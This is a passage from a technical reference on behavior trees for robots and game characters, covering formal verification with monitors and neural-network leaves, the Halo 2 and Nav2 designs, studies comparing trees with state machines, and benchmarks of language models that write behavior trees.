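### Monitors that trigger a response

A contingency monitor passes its verdict to the tree, which can change its behavior in response. In *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors*, Serbinowska, Potteiger and colleagues (2024) added such monitors to BehaVerify. The user writes a property in linear temporal logic and specifies where in the tree to consult the monitor and how the tree should react to each verdict.

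An existing program, LTL2BA, converts the property into an automaton that accepts exactly the endless runs that satisfy it. After each step, the monitor updates the set of automaton states that are consistent with the run so far. If the set becomes empty, no continuation can satisfy the property, so the monitor reports a violation. If the automaton has reached an accepting state where it can stay whatever happens next, the property is certain to hold. Otherwise, the verdict is "unknown". After a violation, the monitor can reset to report the next one.

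The idea came from work on a drone in a simulated neighborhood. Serbinowska and colleagues had verified its controller on a grid, assuming that the drone moves at most one square at a time. To satisfy that assumption, the drone had to fly slowly everywhere, and flying faster led to crashes and endless loops. The team solved this by letting the drone move two squares by default and only one when either of two monitors reports a violation.

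One monitor calculates where the planned move would end and reports a violation if there is an obstacle on that square. It checks before the drone moves, so the tree can slow the drone in time. The other monitor reports a violation if the drone is about to reverse direction. A drone that moves two squares at a time can keep overshooting its destination and turning back forever, unless it moves a single square to break the cycle.

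Timing is critical for this second monitor. Serbinowska and colleagues compared their monitors with ones generated by Copilot, a NASA tool, and found similar running times. But the Copilot monitor reported a reversal one step late, after the drone had turned back.

BehaVerify can also translate the monitors for nuXmv, so a designer can check the tree and its monitors together before the drone flies. nuXmv proved that the drone with both monitors never enters a square with an obstacle. It also found that the drone can crash without the obstacle monitor and can go back and forth forever without the reversal monitor. Proving that the drone always reaches its destination was much harder. This check took about 25 minutes on a 9-by-9 grid, the easiest case, and the researchers did not complete it on any other grid.

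A monitor can therefore enforce an assumption that an earlier proof needed, with a smaller penalty than obeying it all the time. The drone must still know every obstacle in advance, and the leaf that moves it must move it by exactly the number of squares the tree selected. The monitor's forecast also depends on the accuracy of its grid model, so if wind carries the drone one square further, the drone makes a different move from the one the monitor approved.

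### Neural networks as leaf nodes

All the methods so far either treat the inside of a leaf as unknown or rely on someone's description of it. Neither is necessary when the leaf is a small neural network. *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification* (Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) extends BehaVerify to trees in which a network chooses a node's status or sets a blackboard variable.

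The paper puts a neural network into a nuXmv model in two ways. One reproduces the network's arithmetic inside nuXmv, using fixed-length binary numbers. The other runs the network on every possible input during translation and gives nuXmv a table of the results. A version with floating-point numbers, the usual format for neural networks, was too slow to be useful.

The main test was again a drone on a grid. Its network receives the positions of the drone and the target and returns a direction or "no move". These are the times nuXmv took on a small grid to prove that the drone never hits an obstacle:

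| Neurons in the network | Arithmetic inside nuXmv | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.15 s | 0.07 s |
| 200 | 96.36 s | 0.06 s |
| 300 | 153.37 s | 0.07 s |

With the table, the check depends on the number of inputs and not on the size of the network, because nuXmv is given only inputs and outputs. On a larger grid with 6.25 million combinations of drone and target positions, nuXmv took 29.32 seconds to prove the absence of collisions. The researchers also tried to prove that the drone always reaches a reachable target, but they stopped that run after an hour.

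The checks also found faults in badly trained networks. One network steered the drone into an obstacle from a particular square, and another left it stuck before it reached the target. In both cases nuXmv produced the path as a counterexample.

In the aircraft collision-avoidance example, which also appears in Serbinowska's dissertation, the system's previous advice determines which of the five 300-neuron networks runs. Each network receives five numbers: the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Serbinowska and colleagues limited each number to a small range of whole values. Their smallest test used 51 distances, three values for each angle and six for each speed, for a total of 16,524 combinations.

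| Inputs | Running the networks and writing the model | Building the model in nuXmv | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,524 | 1.6 s | 2.6 s | 2.6 s |
| 109,989 | 9.2 s | 20.6 s | 12.2 s |
| 456,775 | 38.3 s | 115.3 s | stopped after 10 minutes |

Within the first two ranges, nuXmv proved properties such as "if the previous advice was a strong left turn, the next is a weak left turn". The largest test failed, although it had far fewer inputs than the drone's 6.25 million. Serbinowska and colleagues suspect the cause is the five separate tables, which all set the same variable.

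These properties concern the advice, not whether the aircraft stay apart. To study that, the researchers built a second model in which the aircraft move in response to the advice. nuXmv proved that the distance between them never falls below a limit, but the model rounds positions heavily and checks the distance only once every six seconds, so the aircraft could collide between checks. The researchers state that the model cannot support a claim that the real system is correct.

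Modeling the network inside the leaf removes the assumption about what the network computes, but only for the inputs in the model. A table of whole-number distances omits 100,000.5 feet, where the network might give different advice. With the fixed-digit method, the user must allow enough digits, and the rounding can differ from that of the deployed network. Both methods also assume that the inputs are correct, so a drone with an error in its position estimate may receive the direction meant for a different square.

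The table method suits networks with a few coarse inputs, such as grid positions. It cannot handle networks that interpret camera images, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible images even at 10 by 10 pixels in black and white. Serbinowska and colleagues propose using specialized tools to prove general statements about a network and giving nuXmv only those statements, but have not yet built this.

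## Trees and state machines in deployed robot code and in a direct comparison

Researchers often test model checkers on behavior trees that are small examples or artificial benchmarks. Designers of finished systems use trees to keep a large set of behaviors manageable, and they add features that the formal definitions leave out. Two well-documented examples are Nav2, the navigation software of ROS 2, and the computer-controlled characters in the game Halo 2.

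### Halo 2

The game studio Bungie wanted the characters in Halo 2 to do many things and still make sense to the player. *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI* (Isla, 2005) describes how the team organized about 50 core behaviors, such as fighting, searching and fleeing. Isla calls the structure both a hierarchical state machine and a behavior tree, but notes that it is strictly a directed acyclic graph, which is like a tree except that one behavior can appear in several places.

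Every parent in this structure must choose which child to run. In many systems of the time, each child returned a number rating its relevance, and the parent ran the child with the highest number. Isla found this feasible with two or three children but almost impossible to tune with twenty, especially for a rule such as "fight, unless the player drives up in a vehicle, in which case get in". Bungie replaced the numbers with yes-no tests. Most parents went down a priority list and ran the first child whose test passed, and a child higher in the list could interrupt it on any later tick. This resembles a fallback node without memory, except that a fallback moves on only after a child returns failure.

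A fixed list can't express a priority that depends on the situation, so Bungie added "impulses". An impulse is a condition that points to a behavior defined elsewhere. The vehicle rule then becomes a list of three entries:

1. If the player is in a vehicle, enter the vehicle (an impulse).
2. Fight.
3. Enter a vehicle.

Some impulses make execution jump to another branch, for example from fighting to self-preservation. These impulses work like state machine transitions, so the Halo 2 structure does not run purely as a tree either.

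Isla calculates that storing data for 100 characters with 60 behaviors each, at 32 bytes per behavior, would take about 192 kilobytes, a burden on the Xbox console. Bungie stored data only for running behaviors, at most four levels deep, which cut the total to about 25 kilobytes. That data disappears when a behavior ends, but some facts must be kept longer. For example, a character that has just thrown a grenade must wait before throwing another, and one that has searched for a target without success should not start the same search again.

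Bungie kept such facts outside the tree. It stored some as named variables belonging to the character and others in a record for each possible target, along with the position where the character last saw that target. In robotics, this is called a blackboard. The records hold what the character believes, which can be wrong, so a player can trick or surprise the character.

The set of nodes also changed during play. Testing on every tick whether a leader had died would have wasted time, so a leader's death added a "flee because leader died" impulse to the tree for a second or two. Isla explains that adding the impulse to the tree, rather than making the character flee directly, let more important behaviors still come first. The proof that a tree translates into a finite-state machine assumes a fixed set of nodes, which a designer could restore by keeping every such impulse in the tree permanently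 and giving each a yes-no variable that switches it on.

### Nav2's default tree

Nav2 receives a goal position and drives the robot there. It reads its tree from an XML file that the user names in a parameter, according to ROS's *nav2_bt_navigator* page, so users can change the navigation logic by supplying a different file. Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* prints the default tree in full. This simplified version omits five nodes that select components such as the path planner:

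```
Recovery node, 6 retries
├── Pipeline sequence
│   ├── Rate controller, once a second
│   │   └── Recovery node, 1 retry
│   │       ├── Keep the current path or compute a new one
│   │       └── If it would help, clear the global costmap
│   └── Recovery node, 1 retry
│       ├── Follow the path
│       └── If it would help, clear the local costmap
└── Sequence
    ├── Would a recovery help?
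    └── Reactive fallback
        ├── Has the goal changed?
        └── Round robin: clear both costmaps, turn, wait, back up
```

A costmap is a grid that records where obstacles are. The planner uses the global costmap, and the path follower uses the local one. The second child of each recovery node is its repair action. Clearing a costmap can help if it still contains an obstacle that has moved away.

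The interpreter ticks the tree 100 times a second, but the rate controller passes a tick to the planning branch only once a second to avoid needless planning requests. Near the goal, the tree keeps the current path as long as it is free of obstacles and the goal has not changed. Replanning at close range can make the robot drive in unnecessary loops because small errors in its estimated position matter more.

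Suppose the robot gets stuck. The path follower fails, clearing the local costmap does not help, and the upper branch returns failure. The lower branch then clears both costmaps, and the robot tries again. If that attempt fails, the tree moves on to a quarter turn, and if the turn fails, it goes straight to a five-second wait. After another failed attempt, the robot backs up 30 centimetres. If this frees it, the robot drives to its goal and the tree returns success, a status that does not show the earlier failures.

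Most of the control nodes in this tree carry memory.

| Node | What it keeps between ticks |
|---|---|
| Recovery node | the child it is running and the number of retries so far |
| Pipeline sequence | how far through its children it has progressed |
| Rate controller | when it last passed on a tick |
| Round robin | which recovery comes next |
| Sequence | the child to resume |
| Reactive sequence, reactive fallback, inverter | nothing |

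The pipeline sequence is unusual because it keeps ticking its earlier children while a later one runs, which lets the robot replan as it drives. If planning is still running at the start, the node waits. Once the robot is following a path, Nav2 ticks the path follower even if planning returns running again. The node therefore needs memory, because it responds differently to the same status from the first child at different times.

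Memory nodes can skip checks that should be repeated, as in the drone that failed to land with a critical battery. Nav2's designers avoid this for new goals by putting "Has the goal changed?" under a reactive fallback, which repeats the check on every tick, so a new goal interrupts a turn or a wait. Their walkthrough suggests using the same pattern for a low-battery test, placed to the left of the whole navigation tree.

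The blackboard carries more information than the tree's three statuses. When planning or path following fails, the action writes an error code, which later conditions use to check whether a recovery would help. This lets the tree distinguish between kinds of failure that all return the same status. The blackboard also adds variables to any model of the tree. The retry counters and the round robin have only a few values each. The path on the blackboard, however, is a list of positions, which a designer would have to reduce to something like "none", "clear" or "blocked" before a checker could list the states.

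Nav2 also uses state machines. Its *Navigation Concepts* describes how each server starts up and shuts down by moving through its own small state machine, which makes the order of these steps predictable.

### What open-source robot projects contain

Ghzouli and colleagues searched GitHub for ROS projects that used behavior trees or state machines, up to the end of 2021. They removed copies, coursework and tutorials, and counted the remaining projects.

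| Library | Format | Projects | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMACH | state machine | 560 | 2,065 |
| FlexBE | state machine | 60 | 442 |
| BehaviorTree.CPP | behavior tree | 141 | 595 |
| py-trees for ROS | behavior tree | 28 | 63 |

State machines outnumbered trees by almost four to one, but trees were spreading faster. Between 2018 and 2021, the number of active projects grew by a factor of almost 10 for both tree libraries, compared with 6.5 for FlexBE and 1.6 for SMACH, the state-machine libraries. Ghzouli and colleagues suspect that Nav2's adoption of BehaviorTree.CPP caused much of that library's growth. These figures cover only public code, so they may not reflect what companies use in their products.

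The researchers then examined 75 models of each kind. On average, the trees had 26 nodes and a depth of five, and the state machines had nine states. The trees didn't necessarily describe bigger tasks, because a third of their nodes were control nodes, which have no counterpart among a machine's states, and many tests that are leaves in a tree are part of the code or the transitions in a machine. Nav2's default tree is larger than average, with 38 nodes and a depth of eight.

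Developers used a narrow part of what the libraries offer. Sequences made up 56% of the control nodes, fallbacks 21%, decorators 16% and parallel nodes 7%. None of the 75 trees had a custom control node. Decorators were about three times as common in BehaviorTree.CPP as in py-trees. Ghzouli and colleagues attribute this to Groot, the graphical editor for BehaviorTree.CPP, which displays decorators. In py-trees it is easier to write the same logic in ordinary Python, but viewers and model checkers that process only the tree cannot detect it there.

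The state machines were even simpler. Only 12% used ready-made control structures, such as loops or concurrent states, and only 14 of the 75 contained nested machines. Eleven of those 14 used FlexBE, which also has a graphical editor.

Advocates of behavior trees often claim that trees make code easy to reuse. The study distinguishes reusing a skill, which is a single action, from reusing a task, which combines several.

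| Method of reuse | Trees: skills | Trees: tasks | Machines: skills | Machines: tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer to it again within the same model | 30% | 18% | 1% | few or none |
| Import it from another file | 56% | 3% | 67% | 8% |
| Copy it and edit the copy | 16% | 48% | 20% | 29% |

Each percentage is a share of the 75 models of that kind. Developers usually imported skills, but they mostly copied tasks they needed again. One drone project, for example, adapted the same tree for delivering parcels and for scheduling routes. Alliander's *Nav2* page describes a tree based on Nav2's default, with the replanning rate raised from 1 to 4 times a second.

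Trees allowed more reuse within a model than state machines did. In a tree for a retirement-home robot, several branches refer to a single "recharge" subtree, so a correction there applies to all of them. If each branch had its own copy, each copy would have to be corrected separately, and a proof about the original would not automatically hold for an edited copy.

### The same robot under both formats

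The mining study can't show which format is easier to work with, because the projects had different tasks and developers. In their 2024 comparison, Iovino and colleagues changed only the format. A simulated robot with an arm on a wheeled base had to fetch a cube and put it on a delivery table. The tree ran in py-trees and the state machine in SMACH, and both called the same code for driving, picking and placing.

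A plain state machine with one state per step worked only if every step succeeded. To make it recover from errors, the researchers added a state called SELECTOR. Any failed action led to SELECTOR, which checked the robot and its surroundings to choose the next state. With this addition, the robot behaved much the same under both formats. Unlike the state machine, which ended when the task was complete, the tree kept receiving ticks, so the robot would fetch the cube again if somebody moved it.

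They compared the formats on four properties:

- For **modularity**, they counted edits, meaning the nodes, states and connections that a change adds or removes.
- For **reactivity**, they counted the edits needed to turn a plain step-by-step plan into one that can recover. The four-state machine needed 15. A tree needs none, because its interpreter starts from the root on every tick.
- For **readability**, they counted the elements in the diagram.
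- For **design**, they discussed the options without a numerical measure.

They then extended the task as an engineer might, first adding a recharging behavior that could interrupt everything else and then adding docking at the end. A second test began with a harder task that required the robot to search for five cubes, deliver them and dock.

| Change | Edits to the tree | Edits to the machine | Elements in the tree afterwards | Elements in the machine afterwards |
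|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube, at the start | – | – | 27 | 24 |
| Add recharging | 8 | 8 | 35 | 32 |
| Then add docking | 6 | 8 | 41 | 38 |
| Five cubes, at the start | – | – | 153 | 114 |
| Add recharging | 6 | 26 | 159 | 140 |

On the small task, the formats were close. Iovino and colleagues give both six and eight as the number of edits needed to add docking to the state machine. Six is the net growth of the diagram, and eight also counts the old transition that the engineer removes and the one that replaces it. On the large task, the state machine needed 26 edits and the behavior tree needed six.

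Trees do less well on the readability counts, with more elements than the state machines in every row. By the researchers' formulas, the machine's diagram becomes larger than the tree's once two behaviors can interrupt all the others. If a tree's connecting lines are left out, since they follow from the positions of the nodes, the researchers count 80 elements in the final tree and 140 in the machine. Neither count measures whether people understand the diagram. Iovino and colleagues consider state machines more intuitive at first, because the arrows from a state show what can happen next, and they expect trees to take more training.

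The experiment therefore shows only that certain changes to a tree stay small as the task grows, not that trees are easier. It did not measure engineers' time or mistakes, and an edit to the diagram can be trivial or difficult in code. The count may also understate the work needed to change the state machine. In SMACH, every state's code had to check the battery, so adding recharging meant changing the code for each state as well as drawing a transition.

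Changing the order of priorities also takes more edits in a state machine than in a behavior tree. Suppose the robot also needs an emergency shutdown that takes precedence over recharging. In the tree, the engineer puts the shutdown branch to the left of the recharging branch. In the machine, the order depends on which condition each state tests first, so the engineer has to edit every state to reverse it.

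### Interruptions and hierarchical machines

Most of the gap on the large task comes from the transitions needed for interruptions. If a new behavior can interrupt any of n states and return to any of them, a flat machine needs up to n transitions into the new state and n out of it, or up to 44 for the 22 task states of the five-cube machine. The tree needs one new subtree of three nodes, however large the rest of the tree is.

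SELECTOR reduces the 44. The robot still needs 22 transitions into the recharging state, but after recharging it goes to SELECTOR, which already has a transition to every task state. Adding the recharging state therefore takes 4 + n edits, or 26: the 22 transitions into it, the state itself, a transition that keeps it running, and one transition in each direction between it and SELECTOR. SELECTOR also has to choose which task to resume. The recharging state does not record which task it interrupted, so the choice depends on current conditions, such as whether the robot is holding a cube.

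Defenders of state machines can reply that the machines can be hierarchical. A designer can put all 22 states inside one outer state, then draw one transition from the outer state to "recharge" and another back. A history marker, a standard feature of statecharts, resumes whichever inner state was active. This design needs two transitions instead of 44, and the number stays at two as the task grows.

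The hierarchical machines in Iovino and colleagues' comparison copy a tree node by node, with an inner machine for every sequence and fallback. Changes stay local, as in a tree, but the diagrams become very large. The one-cube task needs about 141 elements, compared with 27 for the tree, and adding recharging takes 17 edits instead of eight. Imitating a tree with a state machine is therefore cumbersome, but these figures do not apply to the different hierarchical design with one outer state, which the researchers did not measure.

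They object to hierarchy in general because designers have to build the groups by hand, and because adding or removing states inside a group remains difficult. This is fair when different interruptions apply to different sets of states, since the groups must then follow several patterns at once. But when a single interruption applies everywhere, as in the experiment, the hierarchical machine avoids the problem of 2n transitions.

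Developers may also see little reason to switch formats or add nesting because their machines are small. The average machine in the mining study had nine states, so adding an interruption would take 13 edits by the 4 + n rule. They may also keep their machines small because large ones are hard to maintain, as Ghzouli and colleagues suggest.

State machines can take less computation to run. *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (Ratnayake, Pritchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that a state machine can wait for an event, while a tree needs continual ticks. To reduce this overhead, Nav2 limits how often the planner runs, and Halo 2 adds some impulses only after the relevant event. Bungie also tagged behaviors with labels such as "driver" or "on foot", so that a quick comparison could rule out whole branches before the game ran their full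 tests.

### How developers check these plans

Isla's account and the comparison by Iovino and colleagues both describe ways of finding faults, but neither reports a formal check of the plan. Two accounts are too few to show how common formal checking is, and the mining study did not examine testing.

At Bungie, programmers could insert an impulse whose test never passed. It never changed what a character did, but its code ran whenever the game reached it in the priority list, so programmers could use it to write to a log or print debugging information. They had to name any such special-purpose code and add it to a global list so that it would be harder to forget.

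People also reviewed the riskiest settings, the "styles" that level designers could give a squad. A style listed allowed and forbidden behaviors, and a bad one could leave a character with nothing it was allowed to do, so Bungie kept a small library of styles, each approved by the lead designer and the AI programmer. A program could do part of this review by checking every combination of style and tags and reporting those that leave no behavior available. It would miss cases where a behavior is allowed but its own test, written as ordinary code, fails.

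Iovino and colleagues tested their plans in the Gazebo simulator and then ran the docking version on a real two-armed ABB robot. The robot interrupted a delivery to recharge, resumed it and docked. The low battery was simulated and recharging was instantaneous, so the run tested switching between behaviors and not the battery readings. They could follow a run with a version of py-trees that colors the current node yellow, successful nodes green and failed nodes red. They mention that developers could verify subtrees with linear temporal logic, but did not do so themselves.

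They also describe a fault that such a check could catch. To place a cube, the robot must be holding it and must be at the delivery table. If the tree tests the location first, the robot drives to the table without the cube and then sets off to fetch it. As soon as it leaves, the location test fails, so it turns back, and it repeats this forever. The planner that generated their trees avoids the fault by testing the conditions in the order the plan achieves them. For a tree written by hand, a developer could find the loop by watching a simulation, or a model checker could find it as a counterexample to "the cube is eventually delivered".

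The libraries differ in how much they help developers inspect and check their models. Groot can show a BehaviorTree.CPP tree as it runs, and SMACH has a viewer for inspecting a running machine. According to Ghzouli and colleagues, FlexBE also checks a machine before generating code, for example to confirm that the data each state needs exists and has been set up correctly. It repeats its checks before applying a change to a running machine. SMACH does not check a model before running it.

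A more basic obstacle is that many plans can't easily run apart from the robot's other software. Ghzouli and colleagues found that most models were tightly mixed with code that calls the rest of the system. Even displaying a py-trees model for ROS can require a working simulation or the robot itself. The researchers recommend sending all communication through the blackboard, so that a test program can set the inputs and read which actions the tree selects without a robot. Both tree libraries allow this, but the researchers did not see it in the projects they examined.

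## Trials of language models that write behavior trees

Writing a behavior tree by hand requires knowing the robot's skills, their parameters and how a failure in one leaf affects the rest of the tree. Since 2023, researchers have tried using language models for this. One advantage of the format is that the model only has to write a short file in a fixed notation, and another program can reject a faulty file before the robot moves.

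### From an instruction to a running tree

Most of these systems work in four steps:

1. The language model receives an instruction in everyday language and a skill library, which lists the actions and conditions the robot offers, with their parameters.
2. The model writes a tree with those skills as leaf nodes, usually in XML or in JSON, another text format for structured data.
3. A program checks the file without running it, which is known as static validation.
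4. An interpreter such as BehaviorTree.CPP or py-trees runs the tree.

Battistini, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Behavior Tree Generation*, give the example "Place the teapot on the stove", with three permitted actions. The tree is a plain sequence:

```
Sequence
├── Navigate to (teapot)
├── Grasp (teapot)
├── Navigate to (stove)
└── Place on top (stove)
```

A static validator usually checks that the interpreter can read the file, that the tree uses only permitted control nodes and skills, and that every skill has suitable parameters. It would reject this tree if it contained "boil", which is not in the library, or if "grasp" had no object. It would accept the tree with its first two leaves swapped, although the robot would then reach for a teapot on the other side of the kitchen.

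Two early systems used models with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). LLM-BRAIn learned from 8,500 synthetic examples and had no validation step. *BTGenBot* (2024) learned from about 600 behavior trees in real robot projects.

In *Code-BT*, the model writes a restricted form of Python, which another program converts to XML. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues, 2025), human designers write the tree, and GPT-4 only chooses which of the tree's ready-made behaviors to activate. The paper reports about 94% accuracy from command to execution. Because the control flow stays as the designers wrote it, they can check it once instead of after every command.

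### A small model trained on 5,204 trees

In *BTGenBot-2*, Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci (2026) trained a model with only one billion parameters to write trees for BehaviorTree.CPP, so that a robot could run it without an internet connection. On an older consumer graphics card, the model writes a tree in about 5 to 11 seconds.

Their training data began with 594 trees that Ghzouli and colleagues had collected from open-source robot projects, of which 570 passed a syntax check. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote three variants of each tree and then three variants of each of those. Cleaning left 5,204 synthetic trees with an average of 11 nodes. GPT-4o mini also wrote a task description and a list of actions for each tree. The researchers checked by eye that descriptions matched their trees, but only for a subset, so some examples may pair a tree with the wrong task.

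The test had 52 simulated tasks, of which 32 involved navigation and 20 involved moving objects on a table. In the first round, each model received the task and the list of actions but no example of a finished tree, a setup known as zero-shot.

| Model | Easy (of 18) | Medium (of 18) | Hard (of 16) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTGenBot-2 with error recovery | 18 | 17 | 12 | 90.38% |
| BTGenBot-2 | 17 | 15 | 12 | 84.61% |
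| Claude Opus 4.1 with error recovery | 18 | 15 | 7 | 76.92% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 17 | 15 | 5 | 71.15% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17 | 13 | 4 | 65.38% |
| First BTGenBot | 13 | 10 | 7 | 57.69% |

BTGenBot-2 and GPT-5 Thinking score the same on the easy and medium tasks. The seven-task difference between them comes entirely from the hard tasks, which require unfamiliar actions, recovery from faults and more complex reasoning. Izzo and colleagues chose the hard tasks to differ from the original 594 trees, so the small model is unlikely to have solved 12 out of 16 simply by memorization.

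Still, 52 tasks is a small sample, and the 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals overlap, at about 72% to 93% for BTGenBot-2 and 57% to 83% for GPT-5 Thinking. The gap on the hard tasks is less likely to be due to chance. If the two models were equally good and the tasks were independent, a gap of seven or more would appear in about 3% of such comparisons.

The comparison also favors BTGenBot-2 because it was trained on thousands of trees in the required format. When the researchers added one finished tree to the prompt, GPT-5 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.1 each rose to 44 of 52 tasks, matching BTGenBot-2's score without an example. BTGenBot-2 rose to 48 and still led on the hard tasks, solving 14 against 9 for GPT-5 Thinking and 8 for Claude. Unfamiliarity with the format therefore explains only part of the original gap. Both general models date from August 2025, and their developers have since released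 several stronger ones, so the table is a poor guide to how a current general model would do.

Error recovery has two parts. First, a static validator rejects a bad file and the model writes another. Second, if a leaf fails during the run and no fallback or retry node handles the failure, the software prompts the model for a replacement subtree, validates it and inserts it. Model checking done before the run does not cover this replacement. With both parts, BTGenBot-2 completed three more tasks, none of them hard, and Claude completed six more.

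The results also give a first measure of how often valid trees fail. With error recovery, all 52 trees from BTGenBot-2 passed validation. Three human experts judged by majority vote that 49 of them matched the task description. The robot completed 47 tasks, so at least two trees that passed both checks still failed.

The researchers tried only the easy tasks on physical robots, a wheeled vehicle and a small arm. BTGenBot-2 solved 17 of these 18 tasks when allowed three attempts at each, and all 18 with error recovery.

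### A contract supplied by the robot

In the BTGenBot-2 tests, a person put the right list of actions in the prompt. The person writing a prompt may not know what the robot can do, for example if its navigation software comes from another company as a finished program. In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent*, Salfity, Anderson and Pryor (2026) instead let a coding agent get the list from the robot. A coding agent is a language model that can call other programs while it works.

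The robot runs a small server that gives the agent a "contract" with three parts:

- the skill library, with the parameters of each skill and the conditions under which it succeeds or fails
- the permitted control nodes
- optional templates for common patterns, such as trying several locations in turn and picking up an object at the first one where the robot detects it

The agent also receives the names of the rooms, locations and objects, but not where the objects are. It writes a tree and submits it to the robot for validation. If the tree fails, the robot returns a specific error, such as an unknown skill, and the agent may retry up to five times. The robot runs the first tree that passes. The agent cannot change the code behind a skill.

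The researchers tested two language models on 110 tasks in simulation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a commercial model from Anthropic, and Gemma4:31b is a smaller open model from Google that the researchers ran on their own computer. The first 60 tasks are core tasks of five types, and the other 50 restate tasks like these in varied language. Each model wrote two trees per task, one with templates and one without.

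| Model | Templates | Task set | Valid at first attempt | Valid within the retries | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | no | core (60) | 59 | 60 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | yes | core (60) | 60 | 60 | 58 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | no | varied language (50) | 49 | 50 | 45 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | yes | varied language (50) | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| Gemma4:31b | no | core (60) | 51 | 55 | 30 |
| Gemma4:31b | yes | core (60) | 54 | 54 | 50 |
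| Gemma4:31b | no | varied language (50) | 46 | 50 | 25 |
| Gemma4:31b | yes | varied language (50) | 45 | 47 | 41 |

Without templates, Gemma's trees passed validation on the first attempt for 85% of the core tasks and succeeded on 50%. Of the 55 trees that eventually passed, 25 failed on the robot. With templates, 54 trees eventually passed, and four of those failed on the robot. The templates therefore raised Gemma's success rate from 50% to 83% but hardly changed the number of valid trees, so the validation results alone would not have shown the improvement.

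The failures cluster in the tasks that involve searching. There were 12 core tasks of each type:

| Task type | Gemma, no templates | Gemma, templates | Sonnet, no templates | Sonnet, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to one place and pick up an object | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Search two places and pick up the object | 4 | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Search two places and put the object elsewhere | 0 | 7 | 10 | 12 |
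| Search two places, pick up the object and return | 5 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Pick up an object and put it elsewhere | 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 |

Without templates, Gemma succeeded in 21 of 24 tasks on the two types without a search, but in only 9 of 36 on the three types with one. A search needs a fallback. Sonnet could mostly build this logic from the list of skills alone, but Salfity and colleagues conclude that Gemma could not do so reliably.

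The models also did worse when constraints were reworded. Without templates, Gemma succeeded on only 20% of the tasks with reworded constraints, such as "only if needed then fridge", and Sonnet on 80%. Gemma's low score may be due more to the kind of task than to the wording, because the published example of this category involves searching two places and putting the object elsewhere, and Gemma had already scored zero on that kind of task in the core set.

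### A valid tree that leaves the bread behind

One of the simulated tasks is to search the pantry, then the fridge, for bread and pick it up if found, which is the bread task from the start of this reference. Suppose a model writes this tree:

```
Sequence with memory (root)
├── Sequence with memory
│   ├── Search pantry     (action)
│   └── Search fridge     (action)
└── Pick up bread         (action)
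```

It differs from the correct tree in one node. The two searches are under a sequence instead of a fallback. Every node is permitted and every parameter is right, so a static validator has no reason to reject it. What the robot does depends on where the bread is:

| Bread is in | Correct tree | Tree with the extra sequence |
|---|---|---|
| the pantry only | picks up the bread in the pantry | finds the bread, goes on to search the fridge, and fails |
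| the fridge only | picks up the bread in the fridge | fails after the pantry and never visits the fridge |
| both | picks up the bread in the pantry | searches both places, then picks up the bread in the fridge |
| neither | fails | fails |

With the sequence, the robot gets the bread only if there is some in both places. The tree encodes "search the pantry and the fridge", which is close to the wording of the instruction. A single simulated run could also miss the fault if the simulated kitchen had bread in both places or in neither. A model checker would try all four cases and find the fault, given the property that if either place has bread and every action ends and works as intended, the robot eventually picks up bread.

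This tree is an invented example, but the benchmark's failures are similar. In 22 of the 25 failed runs of valid core trees, Gemma's tree ended in failure, an error or a timeout. The researchers mention trees that make the robot grasp an object while it is already holding one. In the other three runs, the tree ran to completion but did not leave the world in the required state.

Whether a tree does the wrong thing can also depend on how one reads the instruction. Another task is to search the pantry and then the desk for snacks and, if found, to pick them up and return to the dining room. The benchmark requires the robot to end in the dining room even if there are no snacks. A tree that ticks "go to dining room" only after a successful pick-up would then leave the robot at the desk and count as a failure, though many people would read the instruction as asking the robot to return only if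 it finds snacks. Checking the tree alone cannot determine which reading the user meant.

### How much the templates and the contract contribute

Templates raise Gemma's score a lot, but the improvement does not mean that Gemma could handle a pattern that nobody had foreseen. A developer writes the templates in advance, and the search template already contains the fallback that Gemma tended to get wrong. Gemma only has to recognize that a task is a search and fill in the object and places, which is easier than writing the fallback. Using templates is still reasonable for a robot that performs the same few kinds of task.

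Salfity and colleagues also tested the system on a physical robot, a wheeled Husarion Panther that runs Nav2. They gave it 14 tasks, from driving to a doorway to patrolling a hallway and facing anyone it met. The templates did not help in these tests. Without them, Sonnet succeeded on all 14 tasks and Gemma scored 13.5. With them, Gemma scored 13 and Sonnet about 12. Sonnet's total is unclear because the published results give it three out of four for a group of three tasks. All 56 trees eventually passed validation, and only three needed another attempt. Salfity and colleagues suggest that the templates for this robot helped the models less than those for the simulator did.

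The researchers judged success on the Panther by watching the robot, and they tried to run every branch of each tree. For a task that required the robot to retry a blocked route three times and then go home, they blocked the route three times. They took off half a point when a tree slightly changed the requested behavior, for example by making the robot spin continuously instead of panning back and forth. Fourteen tasks scored this way are enough to show that the approach can work on real hardware, but not to rank the two models.

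The experiment also does not measure the benefit of the contract itself. Every run used the robot's list of skills and control nodes, and the researchers did not compare the contract with a prompt containing the same information. They argue that such a prompt must be written by someone who already knows the robot, and their system is meant to remove that need. The near-perfect validity may therefore come from having an accurate list, however the model receives it. Results from the first BTGenBot support this explanation. Its training examples had no list of actions, and in the 52-task test just 63% of its trees used only permitted actions.

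### Requests the robot cannot carry out

A user who does not know what a robot can do will sometimes ask for something it cannot do. Salfity and colleagues wrote ten requests that no combination of the robot's skills could fulfil, such as calling an elevator or asking a person's name, so the right response was to submit no tree. They gave all ten to each model on each robot, with the templates available.

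| Model | Refusals in simulation | Refusals on the Panther |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma4:31b | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

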